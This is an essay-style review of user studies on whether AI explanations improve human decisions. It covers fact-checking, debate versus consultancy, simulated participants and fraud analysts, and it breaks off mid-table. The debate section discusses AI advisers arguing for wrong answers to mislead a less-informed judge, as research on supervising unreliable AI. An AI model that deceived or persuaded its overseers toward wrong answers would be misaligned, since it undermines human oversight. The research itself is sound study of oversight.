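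Prose can also give readers facts they lack. Someone checking the claim that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons can learn from ChatGPT that Voyager 2 flew past in 1989 and that astronomers know of 14 moons. The result that explanations add nothing for an ideal reasoner applies only when the reader already has the inputs, so explanations could still help here. But the benefit may come from the facts themselves, so researchers have to compare the explanation with the same facts in another form.

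### Checking claims with Wikipedia or with ChatGPT

Si and colleagues made this comparison with 80 people from Prolific, in five groups of 16. Each person judged 20 claims, half of them true, from a collection that online workers had written to fool other people. One group saw only the claims. Another also saw the ten most relevant paragraphs that a search program found in Wikipedia. A third saw the claims and a short explanation, including a verdict, that ChatGPT had written from those paragraphs. ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5 at the time, gave the right verdict on 78% of the claims.

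People got 59% of the claims right unaided, 73% with the paragraphs and 74% with the explanation. Reading the explanation was also much faster, at 1.0 minute per claim against 2.5 for the paragraphs. The averages hide a large difference, which appears once the claims are split by whether ChatGPT's verdict was right:

| What participants saw with the claim | Correct when ChatGPT was right | Correct when ChatGPT was wrong |
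|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for both verdicts | 73% | 56% |

People who saw a wrong explanation did worse than people who saw only the claim. They often wrote that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted Wikipedia, or that they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the topic. People who saw both the explanation and the paragraphs took as long as people who saw only the paragraphs, and did not do significantly better.

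Which aid is better depends on how often the model is right. If people behaved the same way with a more accurate model, explanations would help more than the paragraphs once the model was right more than about 70% of the time. At 95%, readers of explanations would score 84% and readers of paragraphs 78%. Models have improved a lot since GPT-3.5, so by this arithmetic explanations are now the better aid for many everyday questions. But people would still accept about two-thirds of the model's remaining mistakes, and a better model's mistakes may be harder to spot.

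The 35% is also a rough figure, because it comes from only about 70 judgements. No group saw ChatGPT's verdict without its reasons, so the experiment can't show whether the argument misled people or just the verdict did.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) later reported a similar result about sources. Participants checked answers that an AI had drawn from documents. Those who saw retrieved passages did as well as those who had the full document, and worked faster. Those who saw a language model's explanation were also quick, but they relied on it too much and were less accurate. There was some evidence that long answers made the problem worse.

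### Persuasion as a confound

An explanation can make people follow advice because it informs them or merely because it is well written. When the AI is usually right, both effects raise the score. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tried to separate the two effects by varying how persuasive the text was. Three of the four researchers had worked on the experiment with anchors, and the team reused much of its design.

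They recruited 320 people on Prolific. Half predicted incomes from census records, as in that experiment, and the other half predicted whether a secondary-school student would pass a course. Within each half, 40 people saw only a prediction by the language model GPT-4o. The other three groups of 40 also saw an explanation, which GPT-4o had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style, depending on the group. The explanations appeared word by word, as in a chatbot, so that people wouldn't skip them. Each person made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was right.

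This task leaves much less room for new facts than the Wikipedia claims do. GPT-4o worked from a short list of facts about each person, and participants saw a table describing the same person. The text could add only rhetoric and general knowledge, such as how study time relates to grades.

More persuasive text did not lower accuracy, although the researchers had predicted it would, and no style of explanation improved accuracy over the prediction alone (p = .44). A neutral explanation was enough to make people follow the AI more often (p = .03). The persuasive style also increased reliance, but not significantly, and the extreme style had less effect, perhaps because its exaggerations put people off.

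In a further analysis, the added reliance came largely on trials where the AI was wrong, which would explain how people could follow the AI more without scoring better. The AI was right roughly 70% of the time, so if people had followed both its right and its wrong advice 10 percentage points more often, their accuracy would have risen by about 4 points. However, Marusich and colleagues had not planned this analysis, and in the used-car experiment explanations tended to increase reliance on right advice more than on wrong advice. It is too early to conclude that prose explanations usually make people worse at telling right advice from wrong.

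The lack of a gain in accuracy is somewhat firmer evidence. With 80 people per style across the two tasks, the experiment could reliably detect a standardised difference of about 0.44, but not a small one. The comparison between styles is harder to interpret, because the extreme explanations differed from the others in persuasiveness and also contained manipulative language, which may have made readers wary.

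Readers can prefer a better-written explanation without making better decisions with it. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), 80 online participants judged a model's answers to mathematical word problems. They found reasoning rewritten as self-contained steps more useful and easier to use than the standard version, but they judged the answers no more accurately with it and were no more likely to correct mistakes. The rewritten reasoning was considerably longer, which may have offset some of the benefit.

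### Links and contradictions

Kim and colleagues did include answers without explanations, in a preregistered experiment with 308 people. Each person answered eight questions drawn from children's books of surprising facts, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. They had help from "Theta", a made-up language model that was right half the time. Theta's answers came with an explanation, links to three web pages, both, or neither.

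| What came with the answer | People followed right answers | People followed wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

(People followed bare wrong answers more often than bare right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.)

Explanations raised agreement with Theta's answers, both right and wrong. Links raised agreement with right answers by less, but lowered agreement with wrong ones. Theta was right half the time, and people scored 47.7% with explanations alone and 52.6% with links alone. Assuming people behaved the same way, explanations would lead to higher scores than links if Theta were right more than about 75% of the time. The Wikipedia experiment implies a similar threshold of 70%.

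The reason the links helped is less clear, since 189 of the 308 participants never clicked one. When Theta was wrong, participants got 37.0% of the questions right if they opened a link and 24.2% if they didn't, but those who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. All the links were real and relevant, which is not true of every chatbot's citations. Several participants wrote that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible, so fake links might do harm.

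Some of the wrong explanations contradicted themselves. Theta answered yes to the Brazil question, then gave the populations as 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People followed 69.7% of wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones (p = .002). Only three questions had contradictory explanations, and the researchers hadn't planted the contradictions, so something else about those questions could explain the difference. But Si and colleagues also found that participants who rejected a wrong explanation most often cited a contradiction in it. In one case, ChatGPT rejected a claim about a man's death in Massachusetts and burial in New York, then gave details that confirmed the claim. People don't get this warning when a wrong explanation is coherent.

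### Documents in the same window

Few people click on links, so in *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) put the documents on the screen instead, in boxes that opened with a click. Their 208 participants assessed eight claims from professional fact-checking websites. For each claim, a language model gave a verdict and a percentage for its certainty. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict. A second saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty, which showed where the documents agreed or conflicted with the claim or with each other. The control group saw only a sentence restating the verdict and the percentage.

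The type of explanation had no significant effect on how often people used the AI's verdict, although the researchers had expected explanations of uncertainty to reduce over-reliance. People used wrong verdicts in 32.1% of cases with explanations of uncertainty, 39.5% with explanations of the verdict and 35.5% with neither. All three groups used right verdicts about twice as often as wrong ones.

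Participants also reported what they had based each decision on, and could name several things. They named the documents in 67.8% of decisions, more than anything else:

| Basis for the decision | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained | Numerical control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 71.0% | 64.8% | 67.8% |
| Explanation | 61.4% | 59.5% | 34.4% |
| AI's verdict | 45.8% | 40.0% | 37.5% |
| AI's certainty | 31.0% | 27.1% | 34.8% |
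| Own knowledge | 15.8% | 19.6% | 25.5% |

In the group with explanations of uncertainty, the gap between documents and explanations was not significant. Explanations partly replaced reading, as 83% of participants in the control group opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with explanations. Participants who trusted the AI less tended to use the documents more.

Warren and colleagues conclude that access to the documents let people evaluate the AI successfully whatever the explanation. That is plausible, but every group had the documents, so the experiment can't measure how much they helped. Participants also faced an unusual choice between using the AI's verdict and doing more research, with a limit of five minutes per claim. The researchers introduced these options and the time limit because people in early trials, who had to call each claim true or false, read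 the documents so closely that they ignored the AI. The results show how people decide whether to accept a verdict, which may differ from how they would check a claim on their own.

Showing documents on the screen also has risks. The researchers had removed the sources' names, and participants looked for other signs of quality, especially statistics. Some trusted a document more because it contained numbers, even though they didn't know where the numbers came from.

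### When readers can't check the reasoning

Documents are little help with a hard physics problem, where the reader has to follow the argument. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam to people who had finished high school. The researchers expected them to understand the explanations but not to solve the problems themselves. Each person judged eight answers by the model DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. Each of the five groups had 25 people.

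| What came with the answer | Judged correctly | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.8% | 60.9% | 53% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 56.2% | 64.6% | 52% |
| Argument for the answer | 58.3% | 75.0% | 58% |
| Full reasoning | 60.4% | 76.0% | 55% |
| Arguments for and against | 60.4% | 67.7% | 47% |

The paper concludes that a model's reasoning and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative", and that only two-sided arguments help people distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Its figures support this only weakly. The full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong answers by about 2, and it led to as many correct judgements as the two-sided arguments did. The share of accepted answers that were wrong, which is the paper's own measure of false trust, was highest when people saw the bare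 answer. Each group made only about 200 judgements, so even the gap between 53.8% and 60.4% could be due to chance. Two-sided arguments do look best for avoiding wrong answers. Similarly, in the Wikipedia experiment, arguments for both verdicts raised accuracy from 35% to 56% when ChatGPT was wrong, but they lowered it from 87% to 73% when ChatGPT was right.

The main exception to these modest results is the LSAT experiment by Cohen and colleagues, in which a language model's reasons raised accuracy from 48.5% to 72.5%. The reasons may have helped because everything needed to answer an LSAT question is on the page, so a reader can check each step of the argument against the text. Showing the probability the model gave to each option did not help (47.0%). On the visual puzzles, students given written reasons replaced only 16.2% of the AI's wrong answers with right ones, against 37.5% for students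 given probabilities. That difference was not quite significant, and the two groups had advice from different models, but there was no sign that written reasons helped as they had on the LSAT.

### Judging arguments about a hidden text

Related research deliberately withholds the evidence from the novice, who stands in for any overseer who knows less than the AI. It aims to find ways for people to supervise systems whose answers they can't check directly. In *debate*, two advisers argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. Researchers hope that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie. Debate is usually compared with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time. The judge is then in much the same position as someone reading a fluent explanation from an AI that is right half the time.

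*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used hard questions about science-fiction stories. The advisers could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations that the software marked as genuine. With human advisers, many of them from New York University's debate team, judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Debates were also about a third shorter than consultancies. When GPT-4 argued instead, debate had no advantage. The researchers thought GPT-4 might not yet have been skilled enough at debating or deceiving.

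A few months later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found a clear benefit with language models as advisers. Human judges were right 60% of the time with only the question and the two answers, 78% with a consultant and 88% with a debate. People who can read the stories are right about 89% of the time. The judges were not typical novices, because the researchers had trained 30 people and kept the best 21, based on how much they agreed with each other and how well they reasoned.

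Khan and colleagues also varied persuasiveness, this time with language models as judges. They had each adviser produce several drafts and use the most persuasive. More persuasive consultants made the judges less accurate, while more persuasive debaters made them more accurate. So persuasiveness, which confounds experiments with one-sided explanations, may be less of a problem when an equally persuasive opponent can answer. The verified quotations were essential, because without them an adviser defending the wrong answer could have invented a different story and the judge would have had no way to find out.

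*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) removed the hidden text, so the AI's advantage was now its general knowledge and skill. The 507 participants, split across five conditions, judged claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the adviser. The researchers also arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it (p = .028), whereas with a consultant it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found that debate beat consultancy on factual claims.

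A score of 57.6% is far below the 88% that trained judges reached with verified quotations, and is hard to distinguish from guessing with roughly 100 people per condition. The debate group had also started below 50%, and no group answered twice without reading anything, so part of the rise may have come from people reconsidering a bad first guess. Confidence was a useful guide to accuracy in both experiments. Among judges who were at least 75% confident after a debate, accuracy was 94% with the hidden stories and 74% in the 2026 experiment, though the 2026 figure also includes people who went on to discuss the debate in groups.

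## Cheaper tests checked against real decisions

Experiments on real decisions often take hundreds of participants, so researchers also use cheaper tests. They can ask people to predict the AI's output, ask them how much they trust or like an explanation, or replace the people with software. These tests are useful only if the explanations that score best on them are the ones that would improve real decisions.

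### Predicting the AI instead of the answer

In a simulation task, participants try to predict the AI's output, so researchers can score their answers against that output without knowing the truth about the case.

Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) used a similar task with invented aliens in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* Participants on Mechanical Turk saw a few rules about an alien's tastes, some facts about its situation, and a meal that a supposed AI recommended. In one example, coughing meant that the weather was windy, and on a windy weekend the alien wanted fruit and grains. Participants had to say whether the recommended meal fitted the rules, a task the researchers call verification because participants checked an output instead of predicting one. A second version used symptoms and medicines in place of situations and meals. The researchers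 chose aliens so that nobody's prior knowledge of food or medicine would affect the answers.

The researchers recruited 600 people and analysed results from 452, excluding nearly all the others for failing practice questions. Each extra line of rules added more than 3 seconds to the time people took to answer correctly, and each newly defined concept added between 4.6 and 8.4 seconds. People also rated longer explanations lower, but their accuracy hardly changed. To the researchers' surprise, people were 12 to 15 seconds faster when the rules spelled out "checking the news or coughing" than when they used the term "windy" and defined it on a separate line.

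These results can help someone design a display of rules. But the rules about the aliens were true by definition, so participants never had to judge whether the AI's reasoning was good. Narayanan and colleagues acknowledge that the ultimate measure is performance on tasks that also involve facts about the world, such as noticing when an AI is about to make a mistake. They chose the simpler task because it is easier to control.

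Other researchers have used real models. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) reports that in a 2020 experiment by Hase and Bansal, people predicted a model's output correctly 70.7% of the time without an explanation, 75.8% with anchors and 81.9% with LIME, each with a margin of error of 7 to 9 points. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022) had 1,150 people learn to predict the decisions of image classifiers with the help of feature attribution. How much the explanations helped varied widely across the three scenarios.

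Explanations can evidently teach people something about a model, but this may not help them make better decisions. Someone who can foresee one of the AI's mistakes might still accept that mistake when the AI gives it as advice.

### The same explanations on both tasks

Buçinca and colleagues compared the two kinds of task using the same plates of food and nearly the same explanations. In the simulation version, 183 people saw each plate's true fat content and an explanation, then answered "What will the AI decide?" In the decision version, 102 different people judged the plates themselves. Of these, 18 had no AI, 19 saw only its recommendation, and 65 saw the recommendation with an explanation. Everyone who saw explanations got both kinds, example meals and ingredient lists.

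| | Predicting the AI (183 people) | Making the decision (65 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI with examples (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.44 |
| Trust in the AI with ingredient lists (1 to 5) | 3.40 | 3.68 |
| Share who preferred examples | 62% | 37% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong, with examples | 40% | 63% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong, with ingredient lists | 41% | 48% |

(In the simulation task, a correct answer is a correct prediction of the AI's mistake.)

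People who predicted the AI's answers trusted it more when it gave examples, and most would have chosen that version to help them judge food. People who made the decisions themselves trusted and preferred the version that listed ingredients, but they caught the AI's errors more often with the examples (63% against 48%, p = .01).

People predicted 64% of the AI's answers correctly with either explanation, so accuracy on the simulation task did not reflect this difference. The score was also low. Participants knew the true fat content and the AI was right on about 75% of the plates, so they would have scored about 75% by ignoring the explanations and always predicting the true answer.

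Buçinca and colleagues think the tasks gave different results because people have to study the AI's reasons to predict what it will do, but can save effort when making a decision by skipping the reasons and taking its advice. Participants in the simulation task found the ingredient lists more mentally demanding than the examples, and the researchers suspect that people making decisions avoided this work by trusting the AI when it gave a list. This fits Vasconcelos and colleagues' cost-benefit account of over-reliance, but it remains a guess because the decision experiment didn't measure mental effort.

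A small follow-up study gives the guess some support. Eleven people, mostly graduate students, did the decision task in person while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the examples and ten found them easier to understand, much as in the simulation task. The researchers suggest that talking about the explanations made people study them more closely. If so, the think-aloud method, a standard way to test software, changes the behaviour it is supposed to reveal. But graduate students in a laboratory may simply have different preferences from online workers. Many of the eleven also said examples made errors easier to spot, but they accepted more of the wrong recommendations that came with examples, the opposite of what happened online.

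### How far to trust the comparison

The comparison between examples and lists is the stronger evidence, because each of the 65 people saw both. Buçinca and colleagues also repeated both experiments with an almost identical set-up and report that the main results were again significant, though they give no figures. The main weakness is that only six of the AI's 24 recommendations were wrong, so each person saw only about three errors with each kind of explanation.

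The reversal in preferences is less certain than it looks, because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two tasks. They recruited for each experiment separately and paid $2 for the simulation task and $5 for the decision task. The explanations also differed slightly, since those in the decision task stated the AI's recommendation. Any of these differences could have affected which version people preferred.

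The experiment is much weaker evidence that explanations helped at all. People with explanations got 74% of the plates right, compared with 68% for those who saw only the recommendation (p = .02). But the recommendation-only group had 19 people, and the reported degrees of freedom imply that the test treated all 2,016 answers from the 84 people as independent. With 24 answers per person, a correlation of 0.015 between answers from the same person would be enough to raise the p-value above the usual .05 threshold. The group without an AI was equally small, but its size matters less because it scored 46%, far below the others.

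### A better AI can change which explanation wins

The accuracy figures from the decision task also show why a single overall score can mislead. When the AI was right, people gave the right answer 78% of the time with examples and 81% with ingredient lists. When it was wrong, they were right 63% and 48% of the time. If the AI is right with probability *q*, overall accuracy is:

examples: 78q + 63(1 − q) = 63 + 15q

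ingredient lists: 81q + 48(1 − q) = 48 + 33q

| AI accuracy | People with examples | People with ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|
| 75% (as in the experiment) | 74.3% | 72.8% |
| 83% | 75.5% | 75.5% |
| 95% | 77.3% | 79.4% |

The examples are better with the AI in the experiment, but the lists would be better with an AI that is right more than about 83% of the time. The two are equal when 63 + 15*q* = 48 + 33*q*, where *q* is the AI's accuracy, which gives *q* = 15/18. Above that point, mistakes are so rare that catching more of them helps less than following slightly more of the right advice.

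This calculation assumes that people would behave the same way with a better AI. They probably wouldn't, because people who rarely see a mistake have less reason to look for one. The crossover also depends on the gap between 78% and 81%, which was not statistically significant. If the true gap were 1 point, the examples would be better than the lists until the AI was right about 94% of the time, but if it were 6 points, they would be better only until the AI was right 71% of the time. If there were no gap, the examples would be better with any AI that made mistakes.

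So a developer can't use the experiment to choose an explanation for a 95% accurate AI. But it does show that the developer would need to measure accuracy separately for right and wrong advice. Neither the simulation scores nor the trust ratings provided this.

### What people say about an explanation

Asking people to rate explanations is the easiest test, but the ratings can favor the wrong explanation. People rated the ingredient lists higher on trust, helpfulness and preference, but in the decision task they missed more of the AI's errors with them.

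The same problem arises in matching documents. *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) describes an experiment that imitated assigning reviewers to scientific papers. Participants used an AI's scores to find the article that matched a summary, and some also saw highlights from popular explanation methods. Most of those who saw the highlights believed they were helpful, but they made significantly worse decisions than people who saw only the scores. In one example, SHAP did not clearly highlight a passage about rising river levels, the one detail that distinguished the right article from the others.

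People did better with a tool that highlighted similar passages in the two documents without trying to explain the AI. This supports Fok and Weld's view that help should make the answer easier to check. Participants' ratings would not have revealed the problem with the other highlights.

Ratings can also fail to show a real benefit, as satisfaction scores did in the chess experiment with placebo explanations. With the alien recipes, people rated longer explanations lower even though they got nearly as many answers right. Those ratings seem to have reflected how pleasant the explanations were to use.

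Trust ratings are especially hard to interpret because more trust isn't always better. People should trust an AI that is right 95% of the time more than one that is right 75% of the time, and they should trust either one less when it is likely to fail. A higher average rating could mean that an explanation helped people recognise a good AI, or that it reassured them about a bad one. Ratings still help predict whether people will use a system, and an explanation can't improve a decision if nobody reads it. Buçinca and colleagues recommend collecting ratings alongside measures of performance.

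### Training a model to take the test

Chen and colleagues proposed screening explanations with software before recruiting participants. Their method, called SimEvals, trains a machine-learning model on the information a participant would see, such as the features of a case and an explanation. The training data also includes the right answer to the participant's question. The researchers then test the model on new cases. If it does much better with one explanation than another, the first contains more usable information about the answer.

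The trained model has much the same role as the ideal reasoner in decision theory, except that it has to learn from a limited number of examples. It is not meant to imitate human mistakes, so researchers should use its scores to compare explanations, not to predict human accuracy.

Chen and colleagues checked the method against Hase and Bansal's results and against two of their own Mechanical Turk experiments, which had 20 people per group. In one, participants predicted whether increasing a feature would increase a model's output. In the other, they judged whether the model had learned from faulty data, in which someone had replaced some people's ages with the average age.

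| Question | Information shown | Trained model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would the output increase? | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| | No explanation | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| Was the training data faulty? | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| | Model's predictions only | 67.3% | 40.7% |

When the trained model did much better in one condition than another, people did too. LIME was clearly best for the first question and SHAP was clearly better than LIME for the second, so neither method is better in general. Small differences in the model's results did not reliably appear in people's. On the first question, the model did slightly better with SHAP than with no explanation, while people did slightly worse, though not significantly.

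This does check SimEvals against human performance, but in all three tasks people answer questions about the model, not the world. It therefore shows that SimEvals can predict results on simulation tasks and similar tests, but those results may not predict how well people make decisions.

In *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023) compared SimEvals with real decisions, using records of professional fraud analysts deciding whether to approve online purchases. They measured the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions.

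| Information shown | Trained model | Analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud score only | 9.7% | 9.2% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 7.1% | 10.0% |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 8.1% | 9.7% |
| Score and LIME | 10.3% | 11.6% |

(TreeInterpreter and TreeSHAP are feature-attribution methods for models built from decision trees.)

Neither the trained models nor the analysts did significantly better with any explanation than with the score alone. Martin and colleagues consider this initial evidence in favour of SimEvals, but it is weak evidence because two noisy tests will often both show no significant difference. On average, the models and the analysts both did worst with LIME, but the models did best with TreeInterpreter and the analysts did best with the score alone.

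The researchers also checked whether SimEvals could predict which purchases the analysts would judge fraudulent. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the trained models scored between 0.68 and 0.73. The original fraud score did about as well, at 0.70 to 0.73, without any simulation of the analysts' task. SimEvals may still help rule out explanations that contain no relevant information, but a good result doesn't show that busy people will find and use the relevant information in an explanation.

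### Language models as participants

Recruited participants who use chatbots without disclosing it can spoil an experiment, but some researchers now deliberately use language models as participants. A language model needs no task-specific training, can read the same instructions as a person, and can answer thousands of questions in an afternoon. It matters which human results researchers have compared its answers with.

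Some studies have compared cheaper tests only with people's ratings. In *XAI-Arena*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 rate explanations for qualities such as clarity and faithfulness, sometimes in the role of a manager or an ordinary user. They then asked 48 people on Prolific to rate a few of the same explanations. Across 32 pairs of average ratings, the correlation between the model's ratings and the people's was 0.69.

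This figure pools eight qualities for each of four explanations. Some of the agreement may therefore come from the model and the people both rating explanations in general higher for clarity than for usefulness, which doesn't help anyone choose between two explanations. The correlation was −0.89 on the question closest to a decision, which was how much the explanation would help someone take the right next step. With only four explanations, that could easily be chance, but it isn't reassuring. Even perfect agreement would show only that the model can predict human ratings, and people can rate the worse explanation higher.

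Other researchers use language models for simulation tasks. *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (2024) reproduced most of the conclusions of one human study of counterfactual and causal explanations. *ConSim* (2025) cites that result to justify using language models to test how well concept-based explanations help users predict a classifier's outputs. Sun similarly estimates how useful explanations are to people by measuring how much the explanations improve an automated agent's predictions of a model. This replaces the person with software, and also replaces a decision about the world with a prediction about the model. Evidence that the software behaves like people on the prediction task would support only the first substitution.

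In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, Wang and Hu (2026) compared simulated users' choices about relying on an AI with those of real people. In the original experiment, 50 people saw the beginning of an AI's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer themselves. The answers covered five subjects and expressed strong, moderate or weak certainty, which gave 15 rates of reliance for the simulated users to reproduce.

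The simulated users matched real people poorly. People relied on 90% of confidently worded answers about college mathematics, while one model simulating them relied on 5%. People relied on 7% of hesitant answers about law, while another model relied on 69%. In a separate test with larger models, the best one was still off by 22.5 percentage points on average.

The same model also misjudged how reliance changes from one subject to another, which a simulator could get right even if its overall level were wrong. Its error averaged 8.3 points, compared with 4.6 for assuming that the subject made no difference. Wang and Hu conclude that their results don't support replacing people with simulators. They tested older open models and varied the wording of the AI's answers, not explanations, so newer models might do better on a different task.

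A larger model doesn't guarantee a better simulation either. The largest model that Wang and Hu tested was off by 30.9 points, more than the most accurate one. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) found limited and inconsistent agreement between simulated participants and published human studies, and larger models didn't reliably improve it. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) found that GPT-4o couldn't accurately simulate the behaviour of 30 people.

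The broadest test on explanations is more encouraging. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, gave 14 language models adapted versions of five human studies and checked whether the models ranked the explanations as people did. They argue that a ranking can be right even when the scores are wrong, just as a thermometer that reads too high can still show which room is warmer. The ranking will be right if the model's errors on any two explanations differ by less than the true gap between them.

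In one of the five studies, people made real decisions, predicting incomes from census records. They did best with an AI that showed similar cases, next best with no AI, and worst with an AI that showed feature attributions. Four of the 14 language models reproduced this order exactly. The rank correlation with people's results was positive for all 14 models and averaged 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no correlation.

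With only three conditions, however, a random order has a 50% chance of producing a positive correlation. Fourteen independent guessers would be unlikely to all get a positive correlation by chance, but language models learn from similar text and may share the same habits. Kenny and colleagues also had to reconstruct the cases and explanations because the originals were unavailable. They left a second task, identifying people's professions from short biographies, out of their main results because the language models did so well unaided that explanations had little room to help. This problem is likely to grow as models improve, since a simulated novice is useful only if the task is about as hard for it as for a real one.

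The income task also had no condition with the AI's advice but no explanation. The comparison group got no advice at all, so a language model could put the conditions in the right order by responding to the advice and ignoring the explanations. Kenny and colleagues recommend their method for choosing the best explanations to test on people. To show that it can do this for real decisions, researchers would need to add the missing condition for both people and language models, then check whether each explanation changes accuracy in the same direction for both.

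## Experts doing their own work

A large online retailer uses a model to score every card payment from 0 to 1,000 for fraud risk. The system approves the 82.1% of payments that score below 500 and declines those that score above 617. Payments in between go to human analysts, who look at the addresses, the items, the customer's device and the card's history before deciding whether to approve the order. Two experiments tested AI explanations on these analysts.

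### Half the orders were fraudulent

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, had three professional analysts review past orders for fraud. The retailer already knew the outcome of each order, and the analysts could only approve or decline. They first saw only the order data, then the data with the model's score, and then both with an explanation. The explanation listed the six features that had most influenced the score, in red if they raised it and green if they lowered it. The first two stages used 200 orders each, and in the third, LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter each explained 300 orders. The researchers chose the orders so that half were fraudulent.

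| What the analysts saw | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Legitimate orders declined | Seconds per order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order data | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 |

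The score made the analysts faster, but their accuracy fell to about that of a coin toss (p = .08, significant at the .10 threshold the researchers had set). Jesus and colleagues suggest this is because analysts only see the orders the model is least certain about. Accuracy was 5.5 to 8.7 points higher with explanations than with the score alone, but none of these gains was significant.

The three methods often gave different reasons for the same score. SHAP and TreeInterpreter agreed on 53.0% of the features they listed, while LIME and TreeInterpreter agreed on only 23.5%. LIME used 34 of the model's 111 features, and one of them appeared in 89.7% of its explanations. A reason that applies to nearly every order can't do much to distinguish one order from another, and the analysts rated LIME lower than the other two methods for helping them decide faster.

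### Counting money instead of mistakes

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2024) reports a second experiment, by a team that included several of the original researchers. They thought accuracy was the wrong measure because it treats a $10 order like a $1,000 one, and an approved fraud like a declined gift. They replaced it with *percent dollar regret*, the share of possible revenue that the retailer loses through wrong decisions:

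regret = [ Σ(legitimate orders declined) (β + δλ)v + Σ(frauds approved) αv ] / Σ(all legitimate orders) (1 + λ)v

The terms are:

- *v* is the value of the order in dollars.
- λ is the value of the customer's future purchases, as a multiple of this order. The researchers set it to 3, because customers came back an average of 2.3 times within a year.
- β is the probability that declining a legitimate order loses the sale. They set it to 0.5, since some customers just pay with another card.
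- δ is the probability that the customer never returns, which they set to 0.1.
- α is the cost of approving a fraud, as a multiple of the order. It covers the refund, the lost goods, the card processor's surcharge, and the longer-term risk of attracting more fraud.

The paper lists α as −3, but the formula needs a positive value, because a negative one would lower an analyst's regret for each fraud they approved and make their performance look better. An appendix to the preprint describes α as "a penalty of three times the transaction value", so the calculations here use 3.

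If a $100 order is legitimate and the analyst approves it, the retailer gets $100 now and expects another $300 later. Declining that order costs 0.5 × $100 + 0.1 × $300 = $80. Approving a fraudulent $100 order costs $300, and declining one costs nothing. Declining therefore loses less money on average once the probability of fraud exceeds 80/380, or about 21%, even though most orders near that threshold are legitimate.

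If 15 of 100 such orders are fraudulent, the possible revenue is 85 × $400 = $34,000. An analyst who declines 10 legitimate orders and approves 8 frauds loses $800 + $2,400 = $3,200, for a regret of 9.4%. Someone who approved everything would lose $4,500, or 13.2%. But approving everything is 85% accurate, while the analyst made 18 mistakes and is only 82% accurate, so judging by accuracy alone, the retailer would seem better off without the analyst.

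The researchers estimated these costs from sales records and conversations with the analysts, so the exact figures are uncertain. They repeated the analysis with a range of values for each, including α from 1 to 6, and found no significant difference in regret between the experimental conditions under any combination.

### The second experiment

Amarasinghe and colleagues used the same three analysts and explanation methods, with orders the analysts had not seen. This time, as in the analysts' normal work, 15% of the orders were fraudulent and the analysts could escalate doubtful ones to a senior colleague. The researchers assumed that the colleague would always be right but would take ten minutes. Each condition had 500 orders.

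Two conditions used placebo explanations. One listed features picked at random from the model's inputs. The other listed irrelevant facts coloured red or green at random, such as the seconds on the order's timestamp or whether the price contained a 4.

| What the analysts saw | Regret | Seconds per order | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Orders escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order data | 9.5% | 79.2 | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% |
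| Data and score | 8.9% | 51.3 | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% |
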